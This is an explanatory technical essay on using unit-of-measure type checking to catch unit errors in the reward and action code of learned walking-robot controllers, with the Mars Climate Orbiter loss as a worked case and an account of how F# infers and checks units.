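# Can unit-of-measure types catch unit errors in the rewards and actions of learned robot controllers?

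## Rewards, actions and physical units: the background

A unit-of-measure type system extends a programming language by attaching a physical unit, such as the metre or the newton, to each number in a program and rejecting programs that combine those numbers inconsistently. Physicists do much the same by hand when they check that both sides of an equation have the same units. Computer scientists have proposed many such systems, but Danish, Orchard and Rice (2024) observe in *Incremental units-of-measure verification* that programmers of scientific software still rarely use them. Robot learning looks like a good place to try them, because a program that trains a robot to walk handles many speeds, angles, torques and durations, and nearly all of them appear in the code as plain numbers.

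### The control loop of a learned robot

The example from here on is a four-legged robot that has to walk at a commanded speed. In *PACE*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such a robot, the DeepRobotics Lite3, which has twelve motorised joints, three on each leg. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time.

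At every step, the robot's software assembles an observation, which on this robot is a list of 117 numbers: the commanded velocity, the body's orientation and rate of rotation, the angle and speed of each joint, and a short history of recent joint states and actions. The policy, a neural network, takes the observation and some estimates of outside disturbances and outputs an action, a list of twelve numbers. A simple low-level controller converts the action into a torque for each motor, the robot moves, and the sensors supply readings for the next observation. The control period, Δt, is the time between one action and the next.

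Training happens in simulation, where the loop has an extra stage. Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe *mjlab*, an open-source training framework that runs each step in a fixed order. It splits the policy's output among the actuators, advances the simulated physics by several sub-steps, checks whether the episode should end, computes the reward, and then computes the new observation. Han and colleagues trained in this general way, running 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for 15,000 iterations.

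The reward is used only during training. Once deployed, a robot needs only the observation, the policy and the conversion of actions to torque. A mistake in the reward therefore affects the robot's behavior through what the policy learned, whereas a mistake in the conversion directly changes the commands sent to the motors. Some policies learn instead from demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done well. The simplest version of this method uses no reward, but the actions still need a physical meaning.

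### The action specification

An action specification is the set of rules that say what each number from the policy means physically and how it becomes a motor command. For the Lite3 the twelve numbers are offsets, in angle, from a standing pose:

q_des = q_stand + a

Here a is the action, q_stand holds the joint angles of the standing robot, and q_des holds the angles the joints should move to. The low-level controller then computes the torque τ from the measured joint angles q and joint speeds q̇:

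τ = K_p (q_des − q) − K_d q̇

The first part, with stiffness K_p, acts like a spring that pulls each joint towards its target. The second, with damping K_d, acts like a damper that resists fast movement. Han and colleagues also subtract an estimate of the disturbance torque, which doesn't change the units. The pattern is common. *CARO* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two formulas on the same model of robot, with different symbol names.

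When a network outputs 0.2 for a joint, the unit has to come from the specification, because the number is the same whatever the unit. As an offset in radians, it moves the joint by about 11.5 degrees. If the conversion code treats it as degrees, the joint moves by only 0.2 degrees. The framework of Zakka and colleagues also accepts target joint speeds as actions, and there 0.2 would mean 0.2 radians per second.

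### The reward specification

Designers of walking robots usually build the reward as a weighted sum:

r = Σ wᵢφᵢ

Each φᵢ is a reward term, one measured quantity such as squared joint torque, and each wᵢ is its weight, a constant that sets how much the term counts. A term with a negative weight is a penalty. Han and colleagues use fourteen terms. The table below lists six of them, with the weights as printed. The last column gives the unit each term has if every measurement is in standard metric (SI) units.

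| Reward term | Formula | Weight | Unit of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking the commanded velocity | exp(−4‖v_cmd − v‖²) | 1.0 | none |
| Vertical velocity | v_z² | −2.0 | m²/s² |
| Base height | (h − h_des)² | −1.0 | m² |
| Joint torque | ‖τ‖² | −10⁻⁵ | N²·m² |
| Joint acceleration | ‖q̈‖² | −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | rad²/s⁴ |
| Feet air time | sum of (T − 0.5) at each foot's first contact | 1.0 | s |

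Reward weights in code also tend to appear without units. The example configuration in *Rewards*, a page of mjlab's documentation, sets the weight on squared joint torque to −1e-4, ten times the weight in the table. Differences in the robots and in the other reward terms may well justify the gap, but a reader cannot tell from the two numbers whether torque was measured in the same unit in both cases.

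By default, mjlab also multiplies every reward term by the duration of a step, Δt, so that the total stays comparable when the control period changes. Δt is 0.02 s at 50 decisions a second and 0.005 s at 200. At either rate, a term that always equals 1 adds up to 1 over a second. Without the factor, it would add up to 50 at the lower rate and 200 at the higher one.

### Dimensions, units and the rules for combining them

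A dimension is a kind of physical quantity, such as length, time or force. A unit is a scale for measuring a dimension, such as the metre or the foot for length. NIST's *SP 330*, the guide to the SI from the US standards institute, defines the value of a quantity as a number multiplied by a unit, so 25 m/s and 90 km/h are the same speed. It expresses every dimension as a product of powers of seven base dimensions. Three of them, length (L), mass (M) and time (T), are enough for the walking robot. Speed is L·T⁻¹, force is M·L·T⁻², and torque is M·L²·T⁻².

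Two features of this scheme will cause problems in robotics. Torque has the same dimension as energy, although they are different quantities. And an angle in radians is a length divided by a length, so NIST treats the radian as the number one. Taken literally, this makes the twelve numbers in the robot's action dimensionless. A checker can still treat radians and degrees as distinct named units, but only if its designer chooses to.

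In *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*, Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025) state the short rules for calculating with dimensions in reinforcement learning and remark that machine-learning practice often ignores dimensions.

- Two quantities can be added only if they have the same dimension, and the sum has that dimension too. The same goes for subtracting and comparing.
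- Any two quantities can be multiplied or divided, and their dimensions multiply or divide along with them.
- A quantity can be raised to a power, and its dimension goes to the same power.

The units in the torque formula are consistent. If a joint has a stiffness of 30 N·m/rad and is 0.1 rad short of its target, the spring part is 3 N·m. With a damping of 1 N·m·s/rad and a joint speed of 0.5 rad/s, the damper part is 0.5 N·m. Both parts are torques, so subtracting the damper part from the spring part gives a torque that a motor can apply, 2.5 N·m.

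Now suppose the programmer types the variable for joint angle instead of the one for joint speed. With the joint at 0.8 rad, the second part becomes 1 N·m·s/rad × 0.8 rad = 0.8 N·m·s. Subtracting that from 3 N·m has no physical meaning, but a program that uses plain numbers will still compute 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 and send the motor this plausible torque value.

A further rule is that functions such as exp and tanh take only pure numbers. Written out, exp(x) is 1 + x + x²/2 + …, so an x in metres would mean adding a number to a length and an area. Reward code relies on such functions to squeeze an error into a fixed range. In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, from the framework whose design mjlab adopts, the velocity-tracking term is exp(−error/std²), where error is the squared velocity error and std is a tolerance. Both error and std² are in m²/s², so the units cancel. The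 tracking term of Han and colleagues has a 4 in place of 1/std², which amounts to a tolerance of 0.5 m/s. The 4 is therefore a physical quantity in s²/m², although it is written without units. If a robot is 0.5 m/s off its command, the term is exp(−1), about 0.37. If the same error is entered as 50 cm/s and the 4 is left unchanged, the term is exp(−10,000), which is effectively zero, and the robot gets no useful signal about its speed.

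The reward as a whole is a harder case because it adds squared speeds to squared torques. Suppose the body is bobbing at 0.1 m/s while each of the twelve joints exerts 5 N·m. The vertical-velocity penalty is −2.0 × 0.01 = −0.02 and the torque penalty is −10⁻⁵ × 300 = −0.003. Measuring the speed in centimetres per second instead changes the velocity penalty to −200 for the same motion, which far outweighs the other terms. The balance between the terms thus depends on units that are not stated in the formula. Under the rules above, the sum is legitimate only if each weight carries a unit that cancels the unit of its term.

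### Checking before the program runs, and while it runs

A type is a label that identifies the kind of value in a program, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list, and so indicates which operations make sense on it. A static check examines the program text before the program runs, while a run-time check works as it runs, for instance by storing a unit with each number and comparing the units whenever the program adds two of them.

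Static checks are already routine in this field. Zakka and colleagues check their entire codebase with pyright and ty, two programs that examine the types in Python code. But ordinary types don't record physical units. In Isaac Lab, almost every reward function returns a tensor (an array of numbers), whether the numbers represent metres or squared torques. Some functions have units such as "[m]" or "[rad]" in their descriptions, but Python doesn't check these, so a wrong unit there has no effect on the program.

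Comments that state units are more useful if a tool reads them. Danish and colleagues built a static checker for Fortran programs in which the programmer declares units in specially marked comments. In their example, a program that computes the height of a thrown object, the programmer needs to declare units for only three variables, and the tool works out the rest through type inference.

A static check covers every line, including a recovery routine that first runs when the robot falls, and it adds no run-time overhead. In *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, Allen (2026) proves for a small model language that removing the unit labels from a program that has passed the check does not change its results. A run-time check sees actual values, including those whose units come from a data file and appear nowhere in the program text, but it reports an error only when the faulty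 line executes. In simulation, where thousands of robots run the reward code at once, that would probably take seconds.

Either would be better than the usual alternative, which is to train the policy and see how the robot walks. Yang and colleagues report that one training run took about four hours on a laptop. A unit error in the reward does not stop a run, because the training algorithm maximises whatever number it receives.

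Checks also differ in strictness. A dimension-only check distinguishes length from time but treats metres and centimetres as the same. A unit-level check also distinguishes between units of the same dimension.

| Sum | Dimension-only check | Unit-level check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 metres + 3 seconds | rejects | rejects |
| 2 metres + 50 centimetres | accepts | rejects until the programmer converts one of them |

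In Allen's language, adding metres to feet is an error, and the programmer writes an explicit conversion to show that the sum is intentional. Some dimension-only systems convert every length to metres on entry, so the second sum correctly gives 2.5 metres. Systems that check the dimension and then add the raw numbers are dangerous because they give 52.

The two walking-robot papers provide a realistic example. During training, both teams randomly shift the simulated robot's centre of mass so that the policy learns to cope with uneven loads. Han and colleagues give the forward range as −50 to 10 millimetres, and Yang and colleagues give the same range as −0.05 to 0.01 metres. Both papers label their units correctly, but someone who copied the millimetre values into software written for metres would place the centre of mass up to 50 metres behind the robot. A dimension-only check would miss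 this error because both values are lengths. A unit-level check would reject the assignment, provided that the number still carried its millimetre label when the program read it.

A check catches an error if it accepts the correct version of a specification and rejects a version that differs only by the error, with units declared in both. Rejecting the faulty version is not enough, because a strict checker would also reject the correct velocity-tracking term as Han and colleagues print it, whose 4 has no declared unit. By this standard, both kinds of check catch the joint angle typed in place of the joint speed, but neither catches a vertical-velocity weight of 2.0 where the designer meant −2.0. That mistake would reward the robot for bouncing, but changing the sign leaves every unit the same. For each mistake, the question is therefore whether the checker rejects a reward or action specification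 that contains it, and how strict the check must be to do so.

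## The Mars Climate Orbiter: what went wrong and which check would have caught it

The Mars Climate Orbiter is the standard example of an expensive unit error. Investigators described the faulty program, and the specification for the file it wrote survives, so we can work out which kinds of unit check would have rejected the program.

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the weather on Mars and relay signals from the Mars Polar Lander. NASA lost contact with the orbiter on 23 September 1999, a few minutes after it began braking into orbit. NASA's investigation board published its findings that November in the *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999).

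### How a small error grew on the way to Mars

Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver built the orbiter and operated it from day to day. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which runs many of NASA's planetary missions, worked out its position and course.

The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels. Pressure from sunlight kept twisting the craft, and the wheels had to spin faster and faster to hold it steady. Before they reached their maximum speed, small thrusters fired so that the wheels could slow down. NASA calls this procedure angular momentum desaturation (AMD).

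Each firing also pushed the craft slightly off its path, and the navigators had to allow for that. A ground program called SM_FORCES ("small forces") processed thruster data from the spacecraft and wrote the thrusters' impulse to a text file, the AMD file, which JPL's navigation software then read. Impulse is force multiplied by time, and dividing it by the craft's mass gives the change in velocity. The file's interface specification required impulse in newton-seconds (N·s), but SM_FORCES wrote it in pound-force seconds (lbf·s).

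One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the same force is a smaller number in pounds than in newtons, and the navigators underestimated every firing by a factor of 4.45. NASA's training document *Lost In Translation* (2009) mistakenly says the figures grew by that factor.

The orbiter had a mass of 629 kg at launch. Suppose the file listed an impulse of 1. The navigators would take this as 1 N·s and allow for a velocity change of 1.6 mm/s. The true impulse would be 4.45 N·s and the true change 7.1 mm/s. If the orbiter coasted in a straight line, the 5.5 mm/s difference would put it 47 km from its expected position after 100 days.

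The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The orbiter had a solar array on only one side, so sunlight turned it more than it turned Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier orbiter with symmetrical arrays. The original plan was to cancel this effect by flipping the craft over once a day. Engineers later dropped the flip as unnecessary, but NASA's board found that nobody told the navigators.

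Radio tracking would normally expose this kind of error, but here the tracking data showed it only faintly. The Doppler shift of a spacecraft's signal shows how fast the spacecraft is moving along the line to Earth, and most of the thrust in these firings was at right angles to that line.

On 15 September the navigators made a course correction that should have taken the orbiter to within 226 km of the surface at its closest approach. Over the following week their estimate of that distance fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The minimum survivable altitude was 80 km. After the loss, they repeated the calculation with corrected thruster data and got 57 km.

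### Where the conversion factor went missing

The board established that SM_FORCES used the wrong unit but did not explain how the error arose. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* reports the developers' explanation. They had reused software from Mars Global Surveyor. The thruster manufacturer supplied its equations in English units, and the earlier team had correctly included the conversion factor of 4.45 in the code, but without a comment that made it easy to spot. The new orbiter had thrusters of a different size, so the developers replaced the old equation with a new one from the same manufacturer, which removed the conversion factor.

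The evidence favours the board's view that the developers had been told which unit to use. By their own account, their files had to follow the specification inherited from Mars Global Surveyor. That specification, Ekelund's *Angular Momentum Desaturation File* (1996), defines the impulse field for every thruster as a value in "Newton seconds". However, Leveson notes that the journalist James Oberg claimed JPL had never specified a unit, and the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* described the wording of Lockheed's contract as uncertain.

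However, the unit appears only in the document. In Ekelund's sample file, the entry for a thruster ends with "IMPULSE BIT= 0.44000" and no unit. The specification's entry for ways to detect and recover from failures is "None."

### What each unit check would have done

Here is a simplified version of the calculation:

impulse = thrust × pulse duration

Suppose the manufacturer gives the thrust as 1 pound-force and a pulse lasts 0.1 seconds. The impulse is 0.1 lbf·s, or 0.445 N·s, which is close to the value in Ekelund's sample. The correct program writes 0.44500 to the file and the faulty one writes 0.10000.

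A dimension-only check accepts both programs because force multiplied by time has the dimension M·L·T⁻¹ whether the force is in pounds or newtons, and the specified quantity has the same dimension. Declaring more variables would not have helped. A system that converts quantities to SI units on entry might have prevented the error without detecting it, but only if the programmer had stated that the thrust was in pounds.

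A unit-of-measure check inside SM_FORCES could have caught the error if the programmer had declared the thrust in pounds-force and the output field in newton-seconds. With those declarations, the checker rejects the faulty program because it assigns a value in lbf·s to a field that takes N·s. It accepts the corrected program, which multiplies by 4.45 newtons per pound-force.

With only one of the declarations, the result is less certain. If only the thrust has a unit, the program prints a plain number to a text file, and the checker has nothing to compare it with. If only the output field has a unit, the outcome depends on the checker. A strict one would reject the undeclared thrust, even in the correct program, but the error message would at least prompt the programmer to look up the manufacturer's unit. A checker that infers missing units, as the Fortran tool of Danish and colleagues does,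 might instead infer from the output field that the thrust is in newtons and accept the program.

A unit check will also pass if a programmer declares the wrong unit, for example by labeling the manufacturer's figures as newtons in the mistaken belief that they are. That may be relevant here, because Leveson reports that the acceptance test compared the output of SM_FORCES with hand-computed values that contained the same error. Whoever computed them may have forgotten the conversion or mistaken the unit of the equation. A unit check would have helped only with the first mistake.

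Still, if the developers' account is right, this was a good case for unit types. The earlier team knew about the conversion, but that knowledge disappeared when someone edited the code. If the output field had carried a unit type, the requirement for newton-seconds would have stayed in the program after the old equation was gone. The new equation, labelled in pounds, would have failed the check as soon as the developers added it.

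The same check would have found no error in the navigation program. Its programmers would have declared the incoming impulse in newton-seconds, as the specification required. The later calculations are consistent with that declaration, since dividing newton-seconds by kilograms gives metres per second, which the program can add to a velocity. The only false statement is the declaration on the line that reads the file, and nothing else in the program contradicts it.

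### The boundary between the two programs

The AMD file is a boundary, a place where numbers move from one program to another and lose their types. Messages and configuration files are boundaries too. A static check covers the text of one program, so two programs can each pass a unit check while using different units for the number sent between them.

Other mistakes in the same file were easier to notice. NASA's board found that the navigators could not use the AMD files for the first four months of the flight because the files had format errors and incorrect specifications for the craft's orientation. During that time, the contractor emailed them about thruster firings. A program tends to fail when it reads a badly formatted file, but it can read 0.10000 in place of 0.44500 without an error because both values fit the same columns.

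One remedy is for both programs to use a single typed definition of the file, so that a static check would require SM_FORCES to supply every impulse in newton-seconds. The other is a run-time check, in which the file records the unit next to the number and the receiving program compares it with the unit it needs. If the entry had read "0.10000 lbf-s", the navigation program would have either stopped or converted the value.

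The second remedy works only if the label comes from the value's type in the program. If the developers had added the fixed text "N-s" to the output format because the specification called for it, the file would have contained "0.10000 N-s" and the navigation program would have accepted it.

| Check | Where it runs | Result for the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension-only | either program | accepts |
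| Unit-level, thrust and output field both declared | SM_FORCES | rejects |
| Unit-level, only the thrust declared | SM_FORCES | accepts |
| Unit-level, only the output field declared | SM_FORCES | depends on how the checker treats undeclared numbers |
| Unit-level, thrust wrongly declared in newtons | SM_FORCES | accepts |
| Unit-level | navigation program | accepts |
| Comparison of a unit stored in the file | navigation program, on reading | rejects, if the label is true |

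### Other ways to find the error

The mission team had several chances to find the error without unit types. The best came from the spacecraft's onboard software, which also calculated the effect of each firing, correctly and in metric units. The spacecraft routinely sent the resulting velocity changes to Earth, but according to NASA's board, the navigators did not learn that these data existed until long after launch. The board thought that comparing them with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the problem. Comparing them with velocity changes computed from the AMD file would probably have been more revealing, because the two sets of figures should have differed by the same factor at every firing.

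A plausibility test might also have caught the error. In Ekelund's format, each thruster's entry includes a pulse's length and impulse, and dividing the impulse by the length gives the average thrust. In the simplified example, the correct file gives 4.45 N and the faulty one gives 1 N. A navigator who knew roughly how hard the thrusters pushed would have seen that 1 N was wrong.

The navigators started using the repaired files in April 1999, and within a week they could see that the files understated the effect of the firings. As the craft approached Mars, they estimated its path from Doppler data alone, from distance measurements alone, and from both together. The Doppler-only estimates consistently put the path closer to the planet than the other two did. Nobody resolved the discrepancy before the craft arrived.

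An end-to-end test would have run thruster data through SM_FORCES and the navigation software and compared the result with a known answer. The board found no sign that anyone had done this. The known answer would also have had to come from an independent source, because one based on the developers' hand calculation would have matched the faulty output. The figures from the onboard software would have been a better choice.

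In the board's second report, NASA (2000) adds that tests of the individual module and of the navigation algorithms did not catch the error. The project had also failed to identify this ground software as mission-critical, so it did not get the closer review that this would have brought. A team using unit types could easily make the same mistake. If it had applied them only to the code it considered most critical, it would have checked the flight software, where the units were already right, and left out SM_FORCES.

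The board named eight contributing causes. The first was the undetected error in modelling the velocity changes, and another was the weak verification of ground software. Five concerned people and organisation: the navigators were too few, they did not know the spacecraft well, training was inadequate, teams communicated poorly, and the handover from development to operations went badly. The remaining cause was the team's failure to carry out a further course correction that could have raised the orbiter to a safer altitude. The team discussed the correction shortly before arrival but had not prepared for it.

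Managers at JPL put more weight on these failures than on the original error. Tom Gavin, the JPL administrator to whom the project managers reported, told reporters that a single error should not have caused the loss, and that the problem was that nobody had looked at the process from end to end and found it (Lloyd, *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*, 1999). Edward Weiler of NASA headquarters similarly blamed the agency's systems engineering and its checks and balances in JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999).

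NASA's board named the use of the wrong unit as the root cause. But it defined a root cause as the first action in the chain of events that someone could have controlled systematically, so its finding is compatible with Gavin's view. A unit check is one such control. Other checks had already produced warnings, which people left unresolved for five months. A rejected program is harder to ignore than an odd Doppler reading if the team makes passing the unit check a condition of release, because work then stops until someone deals with the rejection.

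### What the case requires of a unit check

A check has to distinguish between units of the same dimension to catch an error like this one, or the one in the centre-of-mass example, where millimetres were read as metres.

The sources of the numbers also need declared units, which someone has to take from the documents that supplied the numbers. In a robot project, these documents include motor data sheets and published tables of reward weights. Data sheets normally give units, but anyone who copies reward weights may have to work out the units from the formulas.

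The places where data enters or leaves a program need their own unit checks. For SM_FORCES, the one that mattered was the AMD file. A learned robot controller may have several, including the configuration file that holds the reward weights, the recordings of demonstrations, and the messages that carry commands to the motors. Unit types in the training code won't catch a number that arrives through one of these with the wrong unit.

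## How a unit type checker works

To reject the faulty version of SM_FORCES, a type checker has to work out that multiplying a thrust in pounds-force by a time in seconds gives lbf·s, and compare that unit with the output field's N·s. Most later systems use the method that Andrew Kennedy set out in his 1996 Cambridge thesis, *Programming languages and dimensions*. Microsoft later built his design into its programming language F#. Robot-learning code is mostly written in Python, but F# shows the mechanism more clearly because the unit check is part of the language.

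### The algebra of units

An F# programmer declares units by name and attaches them to numbers in angle brackets, as in `0.3<m>` or `9.81<m/s^2>`. The ordinary F# type for a decimal number is `float`, and a decimal number measured in metres has the type `float<m>`.

The compiler needs to know when two unit expressions mean the same thing. F#'s *Units of Measure*, a chapter of the language specification, gives these laws:

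- Order doesn't matter: kg·m = m·kg.
- Grouping doesn't matter: (kg·m)·s = kg·(m·s).
- Multiplying by 1, the unit of a pure number, changes nothing.
- Every unit has an inverse, and the two cancel: m·m⁻¹ = 1.

Mathematicians call a collection that obeys these laws an Abelian group. The laws mean that a list of exponents is enough to describe any unit. With the base units in the order kg, m, s, the newton is (1, 1, −2) and the second is (0, 0, 1). Multiplying two units adds their exponents, so the newton-second is (1, 1, −1). Two units are equal if their lists are equal.

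The typing rules are equally short. Here u and v stand for any units.

| Operation | Units of the inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x + y, x − y | u and u | u |
| x × y | u and v | u·v |
| x ÷ y | u and v | u·v⁻¹ |
| √x | u² | u |
| x < y | u and u | true or false |
| exp, ln, sin, cos | 1 | 1 |

Taking a square root halves the exponent of each unit. In Microsoft's *Units of Measure in F#*, Kennedy uses √(2gh) to compute the landing speed of a fall from his window. Multiplying g in m/s² by h in m gives m²/s², so the square root is in m/s. In his original system all exponents are whole numbers, so the square root of a length has no type. Allen allows fractional exponents, which some real quantities need. Gyroscope data sheets, for example, often give noise in degrees per second per √Hz.

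Derived units are abbreviations, so once the programmer has defined N as kg·m/s², the compiler treats the two as identical. *Decidable By Construction* (2026) gives an example based on Newton's second law, in which the compiler accepts F − m·a, where a is an acceleration, and rejects F − m·v, where v is a velocity. Both a dimension-only check and a unit-level check would catch that mistake.

This depends on a correct definition of the newton, and two pages of F# documentation define it incorrectly. Microsoft's *Units of Measure (F#)* defines N as kg·m/s, the unit of impulse. Under that definition the compiler accepts F − m·v and rejects the correct formula. The sample in the language specification defines N as kg / m s^2, which F# parses as kg/(m·s²), a unit of pressure, so the compiler would reject both formulas. When the compiler rejects a correct formula, the error at least leads the programmer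 to the bad definition. Sharing one reviewed set of unit definitions across a project is safer than retyping them in each file.

### Inferring the units of ½mv²

Programmers would soon give up on a checker that required a unit on every variable. F# infers most of them, as in this function for kinetic energy:

`let energy (m: float<_>) (v: float<_>) = 0.5 * m * v * v`

The underscores leave the units for the compiler to find. It proceeds as follows:

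1. It gives m an unknown unit a, and v an unknown unit b.
2. The constant 0.5 is a pure number, so 0.5 × m has the unit 1·a = a.
3. Multiplying by v gives a·b, and multiplying by v again gives a·b².

Multiplication works for any units, so the checker has no unit equations to solve yet. It infers that the function takes a number with unit a and a number with unit b and returns a number with unit a·b².

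Now suppose that the programmer declares the mass in kilograms and the result in joules, where a joule is kg·m²/s². This gives two equations:

a = kg

a·b² = kg·m²·s⁻²

Substituting kg for a and cancelling it leaves b² = m²·s⁻². Halving the exponents gives b = m/s, so the compiler infers that v must be a speed in metres per second.

If the programmer forgets to square the speed, the equation becomes b = m²·s⁻². This has a solution, so the compiler accepts the function and infers m²·s⁻² as the unit of v. It reports the error only when other code calls the function with a speed in m/s. Declaring v in m/s as well would move the error message to the faulty line. A dimension-only check would also catch this mistake, but only a unit-level check would catch a mass passed in grams, and no unit check would catch a missing 0.5.

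Some programs lead to harder equations. One function in Kennedy's thesis computes x² + y⁵ + z⁶. All three terms must have the same unit, so the compiler finds that x, y and z must have the units d¹⁵, d⁶ and d⁵ for some unit d, which gives each term the unit d³⁰. This is the most general solution, meaning every other solution is a special case of it. Kennedy proved that his algorithm, a relative of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, always finds the most general solution if there is one.

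### Functions for any unit, and numbers with none

The energy function was unit-polymorphic before the programmer declared any units: it worked for every choice of a and b. Kennedy considers a unit checker of little use without such functions, since even squaring would otherwise need a separate version for each unit. Another example estimates a rate of change:

`let rate (now: float<_>) (before: float<_>) (dt: float<_>) = (now - before) / dt`

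The subtraction requires `now` and `before` to have the same unit u. `dt` can have any unit v, and the result has unit u/v. The same function turns joint angles into joint speeds and joint speeds into joint accelerations. If someone passes an angle and a speed as the two readings, the compiler rejects the call.

In F#, a bare constant such as `0.5` is a pure number of type `float`, which is short for `float<1>`. The comparison `speed < 0.5` is therefore an error until the programmer writes `0.5<m/s>`. If bare constants could take any unit, multiplying a length by `1.0` could turn it into a time, and the check would be worthless. A bare `0.0` is also a pure number, but the programmer can write `0.0<_>`, which takes whatever unit the context requires. This is safe because a distance of zero is the same in metres and in feet. Without `0.0<_>`, a function that tests whether its input is negative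 could not work for every unit.

The compiler removes all units once it has checked the program, so the running program can't print or compare them. The programmer can also remove a unit with the `float` function, or attach one by multiplying a plain number by `1.0<m>`. Numbers from files and sensors, like the impulses in the AMD file, come without units, so the programmer has to attach them this way, and the compiler can't check that they are the right ones.

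### What the scaling result rules out

A conventional type error, such as treating text as a number, can crash a program. Kennedy notes in *Formalizing an Extensional Semantics for Units-of-Measure* that a unit error causes no such failure when the program runs. He therefore defines what a unit check guarantees using a principle from physics, that the behaviour of a correct program should not depend on the choice of units.

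His example is a program that prints a message if one mass is less than another. With masses of 1 kg and 2 kg it prints the message, and it still does after a switch to pounds, because 2.2 is less than 4.4. If the program instead compares a mass of 1 kg with a time of 2 seconds, it prints the message in kilograms, where the test is 1 < 2, but not in pounds, where the test is 2.2 < 2.

Kennedy (1997), in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure*, proved the general result. For a function f that takes a number in any unit u and returns a number in u², it states that

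f(k·x) = k²·f(x)

for every positive scale factor k. Squaring passes. A mass of 3 kg gives 9 kg², and the same mass in pounds, 6.6, gives 43.56 lb², which is 2.2² × 9. The function x² + 1 fails, because it gives 10 in kilograms and 44.56 in pounds, where the rule requires 48.4. A type checker doesn't have to try any numbers to find this out. It sees x² + 1 as the sum of a number in u² and a pure number, and concludes that x must be a pure number too.

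The result also rules out functions with a fixed threshold built in. Reward code often caps an error so that one bad moment doesn't dominate the reward. A function that replaces anything above 1 with 1 would turn 3 m/s into 1 m/s, but it would turn the same speed written as 300 cm/s into 1 cm/s. F# infers that such a function works only on numbers without units, and rejects a call that passes it a speed. The programmer can fix this by making the cap an input with the same unit as the error.

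Unit types also make it harder to write a square root function. Newton's method finds the square root of a by starting from a guess x and repeatedly replacing x with (x + a/x)/2. Allen starts from a guess of 1 and computes a single step for an area of 4 m². In metres, the guess is 1 m and the step gives 2.5 m. In centimetres, the area is 40,000 cm² and the guess is 1 cm, so the step gives 200.005 m. Kennedy proved that addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparison alone are not enough to write a useful square root function that works for every unit. F# therefore has a built-in one. Alternatively, the caller can provide the initial guess with its unit.

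For the energy function, the scaling result almost determines the formula. Choosing the scale factors to equal the inputs gives

energy(m, v) = m·v² · energy(1, 1)

for all positive m and v. Any function with this type must therefore be a constant times mv², and the type leaves only the constant open. That is why the check could not notice a missing ½. A function that mentions a particular unit has more freedom, since it can contain a constant such as 3.0<J>.

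Unit conversions weaken the guarantee. A program that converts metres to feet contains the factor 3.28, which is correct only for the current sizes of the metre and the foot. Allen proves that a program with conversions is still safe under any rescaling that changes all units of one dimension by the same factor, because this preserves the ratio of metre to foot. Under any other rescaling, some conversion gives the wrong answer. The scaling property can also be used to test programs without unit types, by rescaling the inputs and checking whether the outputs scale accordingly.

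### Dimensions, units or both

In his thesis, Kennedy attaches a dimension to each number and assumes one global unit for each dimension. This loses no information if every length in the program is in metres. *A Sound Type System for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements* (Foster and Wolff, 2021) also builds dimensions into the types of Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs.

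F# tracks units rather than dimensions. Its compiler treats m and cm as unrelated, just like m and s, so the programmer has to supply the conversion factor as a constant, 100.0<cm/m>. If the programmer types 10.0<cm/m> by mistake, the units still cancel and the compiler accepts the program.

In Allen's language, each unit belongs to a dimension, and a built-in conversion works only between units of the same dimension. The program declares the conversion factors, and a separate checker compares these declarations with one another. If a program declares that a yard is 3 feet, a foot is 0.3048 metres and a yard is 0.9 metres, the checker rejects the set, because the first two declarations make a yard 0.9144 metres. Without the first declaration, the checker would accept the wrong length for the yard, because nothing would contradict it.

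Allen also describes an analysis that shows whether a wrong conversion factor could affect a program's answer. Any error in the factor cancels if the program converts metres to feet and back, but if it converts only one way, the analysis reports m/ft as the ratio to check.

A language could insert unit conversions automatically. In *Types for Units-of-Measure in F#*, Kennedy reports that early users thought this would be nice but seldom asked for it, and he doubts that a compiler should add arithmetic the programmer can't see.

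### Angles, torque and energy

Nearly every number in a walking robot's action is an angle, and the standard rules help least with angles. Kennedy, like NIST, treats an angle as a pure number. In a program that follows this convention, angles are bare numbers, whether they are in radians or degrees. The sine of 30 degrees is 0.5, but if a program passes a bare 30 to the sine function, the compiler accepts the code and the function returns −0.99, the sine of 30 radians.

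Treating the radian as a pure number also gives other distinct quantities the same unit. A stepping rate of 2 Hz is 2 cycles per second, or about 12.6 rad/s, but both units reduce to s⁻¹. Torque and energy both reduce to N·m. Suppose a motor exerts 5 N·m while its joint turns through 0.4 rad. The work done is 5 × 0.4 = 2 J. If the programmer wants to penalise work but forgets to multiply by the rotation, the program uses 5 instead of 2, and a checker that treats the radian this way would not catch the mistake.

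The simplest fix in F# is to declare the degree as a unit and leave radians without one. The type checker will then reject an angle labelled in degrees as an input to the sine function. Declaring the radian as a base unit too lets the checker distinguish hertz from radians per second. It can also distinguish torque from energy, but only if the programmer declares torque in joules per radian. If torque stays in N·m, as on most motor data sheets, it still has the same unit as energy.

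With torque in J/rad, the work comes out correctly as 5 J/rad × 0.4 rad = 2 J. But formulas that convert between straight and circular motion then need an extra division. If a leg 0.3 m long swings through 0.5 rad, the foot moves r·θ = 0.15 m along its arc, but the checker computes the unit as m·rad, so the programmer has to divide by 1 rad to get metres. The programmer also has to divide by 1 rad when computing torque as force times lever arm, and before passing an angle to F#'s sine function.

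| Code | Radians and degrees both bare | Only degrees labelled | Both labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine of an angle in degrees | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 2 Hz used as 2 rad/s | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Torque used as energy | accepts | accepts | rejects if torque is in J/rad |
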